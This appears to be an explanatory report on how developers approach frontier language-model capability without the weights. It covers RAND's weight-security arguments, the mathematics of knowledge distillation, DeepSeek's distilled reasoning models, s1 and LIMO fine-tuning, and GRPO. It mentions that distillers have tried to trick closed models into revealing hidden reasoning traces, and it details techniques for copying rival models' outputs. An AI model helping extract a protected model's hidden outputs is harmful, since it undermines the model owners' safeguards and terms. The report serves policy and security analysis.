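# Distillation and cheap post-training as routes to frontier capability without frontier weights

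## Model weights, model outputs and why the difference matters

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have long used it to make smaller versions of their own systems. A rival can do the same to a model it does not own, which is why the technique has become a matter of trade and security policy. In cheap post-training, a developer takes a model that somebody else has published and improves it with a small amount of further training, with no stronger model to imitate. Both offer a way towards the abilities of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability at a given date. The companies that build frontier models mostly focus on guarding the file that holds the model's weights. The value of that protection depends on how much of the model's capability outsiders can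 get without the file.

### How training produces the weights

A language model is a very long calculation that turns one piece of text into a prediction about the next piece. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses the term for all of a model's learnable parameters. The architecture, or plan of the calculation, is separate from the weights and small enough for an engineer to remember. The weights file for today's leading models probably runs to several terabytes, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Anyone who has the file and the architecture can run, copy and alter the model.

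Training starts from more or less random weights and has two phases. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds the model text, which for a frontier model amounts to trillions of words. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about four tokens to every three words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text plausibly. It makes a poor assistant, however, because it may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

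Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model does the same prediction exercise as in pretraining, but on a much smaller set of chosen example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems that a program can check, such as sums with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer.

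All of these steps change the same set of numbers, so a finished model's weights contain the results of both phases. Post-training has usually been far cheaper than pretraining, although reinforcement learning at the scale of the best current models is also a serious expense.

### What a customer receives

Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. The customer's software sends a prompt through an API (application programming interface), and the developer's machines run the model and return text. A chat website works the same way but has an easier interface.

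The text a model returns contains little information about the calculation that produced it. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, and a sampling procedure picks one. Customers usually see only the chosen tokens, though some interfaces have also given probabilities for a handful of the most likely tokens at each step.

Customers now see less of the reasoning as well. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert notes that closed APIs stopped returning reasoning traces. They now return the final answer, sometimes with a short summary of the thinking. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls that Google first showed Gemini's traces, then quickly hid them. He infers that Google probably did so for fear of distillation.

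Reasoning traces are worth hiding because they contain most of the teaching material. Lambert gives rough sizes for some public sets of model-written training examples. Stanford's Alpaca, a 2023 chat set, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or about 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning set, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt. An imitator who can buy only final answers misses most of that text.

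None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Users can run it on their own machines and read every reasoning trace and token probability.

Ordinary API access has also exposed some of the weights of hosted models. RAND cites researchers who used it to recover the embedding matrices (the tables that represent tokens as numbers) of several OpenAI models. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model this way, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

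### Two meanings of distillation

People use the word distillation for two procedures. In both, a developer trains one model, the student, on material from a stronger model, the teacher. The procedures differ in whether an API customer gets that material.

The older and narrower meaning is also called knowledge distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it at Google in 2015, and Toner notes that they designed it for image and speech recognition. The student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. After the words "take the tablets with", for example, the teacher might give "food" 60 per cent, "water" 30 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. A student that trains on the whole list learns from this single example that "water" is a plausible second choice and that most other tokens are unlikely.

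In everyday use, "distillation" now more loosely means training a student model on text that a teacher model wrote. That student sees only "food" and would need many samples to work out the rest of the list. Interconnects suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name, and says outright that the technical form of distillation is impossible with API models because they do not expose the right information. Matching probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens in the same way, which Lambert says is part of the reason the method does well within a developer's own family of models.

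Developers distil their own models all the time. A large model is expensive to run, and a smaller one trained on its outputs can keep much of the ability at a lower price. Google's Gemini Flash models, in Toner's example, come from larger Gemini models in this way. The student need not stay behind for ever, either. Interconnects recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of that to good internal distillation from Opus. (This is an informed outsider's account, and he hedges on which version it was.)

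Distillation is an ordinary technique. The dispute is over using it on someone else's model to build a competitor, which the leading American developers' terms of service forbid. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse China-based companies of doing this to American frontier models.

### The case for guarding the file

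The argument for keeping model weights secret rests on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running such a model. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, since a few terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive.

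Stealing weights also avoids the difficulty of developing equivalent ones, which takes computing power, training data and many hard-won improvements in method. According to RAND, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief might infer from the weights file. Leaks are also irreversible, and RAND counted at least one, arguably two, involving one of the most capable models of its day. It pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

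RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to defend than the other ingredients of a model. The file is huge, so a security team can watch for or block large transfers out of the building, and most staff who use the model never need to read the weights themselves. By contrast, training data often comes from public websites, and people can pass on a good idea in conversation.

RAND's more recent work makes the same argument and adds engineering detail. In 2024 it set out five security levels, matched to attackers from amateurs up to the best-resourced states, and judged that protecting an internet-connected model against the strongest of them was not then feasible. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which a developer could put in place over six to twelve months. RAND's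 *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the same month, describes facilities for running trained models at the top security level, which a builder could start on today with proven technology. This is more hopeful than the 2024 view, but the design relies partly on limited connectivity, and RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. A company that sells a model to millions of people over the internet could hardly work under those limits. Protecting the weights also does not change the outputs that paying customers receive.

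*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July RAND report that shares some authors with the 2024 report, compares the theft of model weights with the theft of training methods. According to the report, a frontier weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research needed. A stolen training method, it says, could improve every later model but is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A distiller also needs those things, though in smaller amounts.

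### The challenge, and the two routes

RAND's argument assumes that anyone without the weights file must assemble all the ingredients from scratch, a premise outsiders can challenge. The 2024 report itself left room for this objection by saying that the right level of protection depends partly on whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. It also listed distillation among its 38 ways of stealing a model, in a group of attacks that yield the weights "or a functional equivalent".

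Toner makes a weaker claim. She says a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some phases of building one. She adds that public information does not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI development. The two positions are compatible if "functional equivalent" is a matter of degree. For example, a student model that matches its teacher on school mathematics but fails on long programming jobs is equivalent for some buyers and useless to others.

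Keeping weights secret protects a given capability only for a limited time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace held and computing cost the same, a $78 million training run would cost about $10 million two years later, without any theft or distillation. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, builds a stylised economic model on the same tendency and concludes that measures which raise the cost of acquiring a capability, such as export controls, delay followers for a limited time. The frontier moves in the meantime, so a follower who reproduces the model of two years ago is still two years behind. The value of secrecy therefore depends on the lag between a capability appearing in a frontier model and a given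 follower matching it. If distillation or cheap post-training shortens that lag a great deal, keeping the weights secret protects much less than the cost of training them suggests.

A developer without the weights has two routes, and each saves him something different. In the first, he sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains his own model on them. This mostly saves him the work of making high-quality training data. He still has to do reinforcement learning, in which his model learns from its own attempts. According to Interconnects, generating those attempts accounts for most of the computing cost, and another model's text cannot replace them.

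The other route starts from an open-weight base model, whose publisher has already paid for pre-training, and needs no teacher model. The developer downloads the base model and trains it to reason on a modest set of worked solutions or on problems that a program can check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that post-training methods are cheap and simple enough for small teams, or even individuals, to strengthen public base models in this way. They present this as a risk but do not measure it, and the result must depend heavily on how good the public model was to begin with. A provider of a hosted model can watch its API for suspicious customers, but it cannot interfere with someone who trains a downloaded model on their own machines.

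In practice, developers use both weights and outputs, and the same open-weight model can supply either. According to Lambert, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model (South China Morning Post, cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Outsiders can find it very hard to tell how much each source contributed to a model. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington in July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* noted that nobody knew how much of its advanced capabilities came from distillation and how much from its developers'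 own ingenuity.

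## How a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The original form of distillation trains a small "student" model on a larger model's full set of output probabilities, which a customer of a closed model cannot buy. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large model, or the averaged predictions of several, into one small enough to serve many users. They argued that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. In their example, an image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratio between the two gives the student information that the correct label does not.

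A network first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton and colleagues divided each logit by a number they called the temperature before taking the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$, $q_i$ is its probability and $T$ is the temperature. Setting $T$ to 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature brings them closer together without changing their order, so the small ones become large enough to affect training.

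The student then minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for answer $i$ and $q_i$ the student's, both at temperature $T$. The loss is smallest when the two match. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal by a factor of about $T^2$, and the $T^2$ at the front restores it. Where the correct answer is known, Hinton and colleagues added the ordinary loss on that answer, computed at a temperature of 1, and usually got the best results by giving it a much lower weight.

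Suppose a teacher and a half-trained student both have a vocabulary of three words and have to continue the sentence "She poured the tea into the". The teacher gives "cup" a high probability and "mug" a much lower one. The student also gives "cup" the highest probability, but it scores "mug" and "shoe" equally. The last two rows of the table show how one example pushes each of the student's logits, first when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities and then when it trains on the single word "cup".

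| | cup | mug | shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's logits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Student's probabilities, T = 2 | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Push from the teacher's probabilities, T = 2 | +0.43 | −0.06 | −0.37 |
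| Push from the word "cup" alone | +0.42 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

Both methods raise "cup" by about the same amount. Training on the single word lowers "mug" and "shoe" equally, while training on the teacher's probabilities leaves "mug" nearly unchanged and lowers "shoe" sharply. In a real text, the teacher provides a list of probabilities like this for the whole vocabulary at every position.

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they adjusted one number to correct its general bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks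 like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

### Learning from text alone

A customer who gets only text cannot compute that loss, because the $p_i$ are missing. What remains is a shortcut from machine translation research. Lambert traces it to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers, but there are far too many to add up. Kim and Rush replaced the whole sum with one answer that the teacher considers likely, and trained the student to reproduce it. The loss becomes

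$$L = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_S$ is the student's probability. This is the same next-token loss that developers use in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The only difference is that another model wrote the text.

In the tea example, the loss on the word "cup" is −log 0.576, or about 0.55, and it does not depend on the probabilities the teacher gave "mug" and "shoe". If the student's developer sampled the same sentence many times, the teacher would write "mug" about once in nine attempts and "shoe" about once in 63, and the average training signal would match the teacher's ordinary probabilities. Text therefore contains the same information, but each sample carries very little of it, so the developer needs many samples.

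Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) report in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that training on sampled text is now the dominant way to distil reasoning. Even when the teacher's weights are public, the older method often can't be used between model families because their tokens don't match.

Training on text has another weakness. The student practises only on passages that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. One odd token can take it into territory that its training never covered, where another error is more likely. (On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades text the student wrote, is meant to fix this.)

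### The steps in practice

The distiller begins by collecting prompts. Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that this is now often the hardest step. Fine-tuning sets have run to about a million prompts, each with a high-quality answer. Lambert finds it especially hard to get prompts that come with a carefully designed environment, where the model can act and a program can score the result. The developer will want these later for reinforcement learning. Prompts are easier to find in school and competition mathematics, where one public set, OpenMathReasoning, has 540,000 distinct problems from online forums. Few subjects have a comparable collection, so a developer who wants to copy a teacher model's skill in a new field must first come up with the questions.

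The distiller then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the responses. Responses to the same prompt vary, so distillers often request several. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones.

Bad answers are easy to discard when the correct answer is known, because a program can compare it with the teacher's final result and drop the example if they differ. For questions that a simple rule could not check, DeepSeek had another of its models, V3, judge the response against the reference answer. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because it was hard to read. It is less clear how much filtering helps. Guha and colleagues, who built the OpenThoughts 3 reasoning set in 2025, tried many ways of verifying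 and filtering answers and found that none improved the student significantly. Their results also favoured asking the teacher the same question many times, which is useful when prompts are scarce.

The fine-tuning itself is routine. DeepSeek made two or three passes over its data, with examples of up to 32,768 tokens, and lowered the learning rate as training went on.

A distiller is most easily fooled when testing the student. The test questions may have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, but admits that this cannot catch paraphrases. A more basic mistake is forgetting to test the student before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues reused the data and code of an earlier study, which had compared teachers for students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and added the missing scores from before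 distillation. In most cases distillation had made the student worse at mathematics. The students were recent models, already good at mathematics, that their publisher had tuned to follow instructions. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but scores fell less for students whose weights changed less, which suggests that the training was overwriting something useful.

A student model that passes its tests is only a starting point for a competitive model. Lambert describes the work that follows as long and strenuous, with more generated data, more filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning. He thinks this first round of fine-tuning helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little of its own to build on. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which the American companies are far ahead.

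### From copied style to copied reasoning

The pipeline became popular in 2023 with Stanford's Alpaca dataset, whose answers came from an OpenAI model. The Stanford group fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dataset. In the group's own informal comparison, the resulting model followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. Many imitations of Alpaca came later.

Gudibande and colleagues tested how much these students had gained in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but on benchmarks the students closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The students had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident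 style but not its accuracy, and raters who did not check the facts missed the difference. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that an open developer would do better to build a stronger base model than to collect more imitation data.

This was a fair verdict on the models of the time, but it is no longer a good general rule. Base models have improved greatly since, so fine-tuning can draw more out of them. The teacher models at the time were also weak. In his lecture on synthetic data, Lambert says that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the kind of model behind ChatGPT when Alpaca appeared, was not reliable enough to generate training data, and that the practice only began to work with GPT-4-class models.

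Reasoning traces let a student copy a stronger model's method as well as its answers. One training example that DeepSeek published is a competition problem whose answer is 12. In the trace, the model first looks for a geometric shortcut, then switches to calculus, gets a result that seems too simple, goes back over the steps, rejects one of two possible factorisations and finally checks the number. A student trained on the trace has to predict not just the number 12 but thousands of tokens that spell out a method, including when to doubt a result and how to recover from a wrong turn. The next-token loss is the same, but it now applies to the working too.

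Lambert thinks data without the reasoning traces would be very hard to train on. Distillers have therefore tried to trick closed models into revealing their traces, or have used open-weight models as teachers instead.

A teacher's final answers, without its reasoning, can still be enough to train a student on an easier task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to summarise and label news articles, using only an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's final outputs for 401 articles. Training closed 58 per cent of the gap in summary quality between the student and the teacher. This is a small study by one independent researcher, with 93 test articles and other language models as judges. Summarising a news story also takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem.

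### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek released the best-known test of trace distillation alongside R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned six open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on 804,745 examples, three quarters of which were mathematics and code. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve the models a good deal.

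The DeepSeek-R1 paper is slightly inconsistent about which model was the teacher. According to one part, R1 generated the examples. According to the detailed account of the data, an earlier version of R1 wrote the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, and the other 200,000 came partly from material DeepSeek had already used for V3. Either way, the students learned from a model with 671 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest student.

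The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
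| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

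On AIME, even the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored three times as high as GPT-4o, which had been a leading commercial model less than a year earlier. This is a remarkable result in mathematics, as DeepSeek said, but the same student was far behind GPT-4o on science and programming. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, random guessing would score 25 per cent. The student had learned to solve competition mathematics problems, which make up about half of the training set, but it was not a better model than GPT-4o overall.

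The row for reinforcement learning only shows how well the 32-billion-parameter model learned to reason without a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained the same base model for more than 10,000 steps on problems with checkable answers. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model made over five million attempts. It scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled version, and scored lower on all the other tests too.

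DeepSeek's early trials of reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and the answers became repetitive as they grew longer. A later attempt on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model reached 22.3 per cent, well short of the 55.5 per cent that DeepSeek got by distilling into a newer model of the same size. Small models seem to have trouble finding good lines of reasoning by trial and error, but they can follow them once a larger model has written them down.

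This comparison is good evidence that a developer with a strong teacher should start by copying it. It is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because it tests one recipe on one main base model, and because the distilled student benefited indirectly from the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had first done on a model twenty times larger. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

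### How much a small student can take in

Smaller students score lower in the table, and the size of the drop depends on the benchmark. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scores about 10 points below the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 and nearly 44 points below it on AIME. The choice of base model also matters, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama does no better overall than a Qwen model less than half its size.

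Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the same figures to argue that distillation can shrink a model only so far. Its writer would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, because developers can tune the models to the tests. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than their full-size versions on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge. This weaker recall seems plausible, since a trace can show a student how to reason about chemistry but will include only a few of the facts a chemist knows.

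A correct reasoning trace may be of little use to a weak student. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the student to guide the teacher's reasoning as it is generated. At each step, the teacher, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (QwQ-32B), wrote several possible continuations and proceeded from the one most predictable to the 1.5-billion-parameter student. He and colleagues kept only the traces that reached the right answer. The student averaged 34.9 per cent over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.0 per cent with ordinary distillation and 73.9 per cent for the teacher.

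So the choice of traces helped, but it closed little of the distance. Volume may matter more. DeepSeek's smallest student started from the same Qwen model and scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, where the student of He and colleagues scored 10.2. DeepSeek used about 70 times as many examples. (The teachers and test conditions also differed, so volume cannot take all the credit.)

### Choosing a teacher

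The best available model is not always the best teacher, because beyond some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers have known about this effect for years and call it the capacity gap.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments at Apple on how a teacher model's performance affects its student's. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and amount of training data. To find one for distillation, they trained many pairs of teachers and students, with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and measured each student's loss on text it had not seen. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. As that loss fell, the student at first improved, then stopped improving, and eventually got worse. The student's probabilities also matched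 the teacher's less closely as the teacher improved. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that this happens because of a gap between what the two models are able to learn, and that size is only one part of that gap.

They also found that, with enough data or computing power, a student trained on ordinary text performs at least as well as a distilled one. Distillation is more efficient only up to a certain amount of training, which grows with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A company distilling a rival's model meets the last condition because the teacher already exists.

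Those experiments concerned pre-training and used the teacher's full probabilities, so the results might not hold for a student fine-tuned on reasoning traces, which is the case that matters for API customers. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested this on 15 reasoning tasks, chosen because the teachers scored at least 30 points higher than the students on average. They first compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters. On eight of the 11 tasks where distillation worked, the smallest students learned more from the smaller teacher. They then compared a teacher that writes short reasoning with one that writes long reasoning, and found the effect on only two of ten tasks.

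Kajitsuka and colleagues judge that the capacity gap is real but seldom decisive. Eight out of 11 is a sizable share, but most of the results come from single runs on about 100 test questions each, so I would not put much weight on the exact counts. Their more useful finding is that when two teachers were far apart in ability, the better one produced students that were as good or better, mostly because it answered more questions correctly and so supplied more training examples. On two tasks it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many. When they gave both teachers' students the same number of examples, most of the advantage disappeared.

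According to Lambert, the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two of the leading fully open efforts, have had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and often a "smaller, surprising model" works best. When Guha and colleagues built OpenThoughts 3, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on the benchmarks they cared about. Nobody has a full explanation, but the results of He and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is how natural the teacher's text is to the student, which benchmarks don't measure.

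What a student learns may also depend on its teacher. Chaganti's reasoning teacher was DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B. When an ordinary Llama model of the same size was the teacher instead, the student's summaries did not improve. The ordinary model's students did seem to summarise short articles more faithfully, with 74 per cent of summaries faithful against 55, but only 22 articles were that short.

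This mostly helps developers without frontier weights. If a mid-sized open-weight model is often the best teacher, they can download one and don't need access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Lambert reaches much the same conclusion, and suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them. The exception is a field where only the newest closed models can do the work, since a model that is easier to distil from doesn't help if it can't produce enough correct answers to learn from.

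## Adding reasoning with small fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning budgets

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach its distilled models to reason. Within a few weeks of their release, two research groups got much of the same gain in mathematics from about a thousand examples. Other developers used no examples and instead trained open-weight models by trial and error on problems with known answers. A university department could afford some of these runs. If a few hours of training can create the ability to reason, anyone with a modest budget can follow the leading developers, but if the training only brings out an ability already in an open-weight model, they depend on whoever published that model.

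### A thousand worked solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were competition mathematics, but the team added some of its own, including 182 probability questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams. They sent every question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model through its API and stored the reasoning trace and the answer. They then removed badly formatted items and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and sampled 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces.

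An automatic grader judged 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues also kept those judged incorrect, because they wanted the student model to learn the reasoning process more than the answers.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba that already followed instructions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. This would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumes for a closely related chip. That excludes the cost of 59,000 Gemini queries and the staff time spent choosing the questions.

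The finished model was also run with a technique called budget forcing, which controls how long it reasons. To extend the reasoning, the software blocks the marker that would end the trace and inserts the word "Wait". The model then often rechecks its work and finds a mistake. The software can also cut the reasoning short. The benefit of extending it levels off after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into a loop.

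In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same Qwen model and even fewer examples (817). They started from tens of millions of problems and kept those that strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, often failed. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1 and its distilled 32-billion-parameter student. Ye and colleagues read the correct solutions to work out what made a good one, and selected those with clear steps and frequent checking.

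The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested for s1 | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested for LIMO | none added | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |

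The first and fourth rows are the same model, yet its AIME scores differ by ten points. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely token, while Ye and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 sampled answers. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems. s1's fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from eight to 15, and budget forcing added two more. The gains from fine-tuning are too large to be explained by how the models were tested, but small score differences between recipes mean little.

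s1 and LIMO are both distillation on a very small scale, since stronger models generated all of s1's reasoning traces and at least some of LIMO's. On AIME, the s1 student came close to its teacher, Gemini, which scored 60.0. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that a later version, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. The follower therefore no longer needs a closed model for this step, but still needs someone's reasoning model to generate the traces.

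Much of the result depends on which examples are chosen. A student that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 random examples from their collection scored 36.7 per cent on AIME. Training on all 59,000 examples raised the score to 53.3 per cent, but that student solved only one more problem in the same test than the one trained on 1,000 selected examples, and training it took 394 chip-hours instead of seven. Ye and colleagues found that, for a fixed set of problems, training on the best-written solutions gave scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst. Harder problems also helped. A student trained on 500 problems from past AIME papers scored 51.5 on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than one trained on 500 easy problems, though some of that gain may come from practice on past papers. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a large public set with shorter solutions,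 lowered the model's AIME score from 16.5 to 6.5.

Even so, training on a thousand examples did not match training on DeepSeek's 800,000. DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size scored 72.6 on AIME, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could ever be enough to reach that score. LIMO's gains were also uneven. The model improved on Chinese school exams although it had trained on no Chinese problems, but its score on Minerva, a set that includes undergraduate science questions, rose only from 41.2 to 44.9.

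### How reinforcement learning uses a group of answers

Fine-tuning needs somebody to write the solutions, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems and a program that can check the answers.

The method DeepSeek used for R1 is called GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then computes how much better or worse each answer did than the group as a whole, a quantity called the advantage:

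$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group, and the next update will push the probability of the two correct answers up strongly and that of the six wrong ones down gently.

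| Correct answers out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

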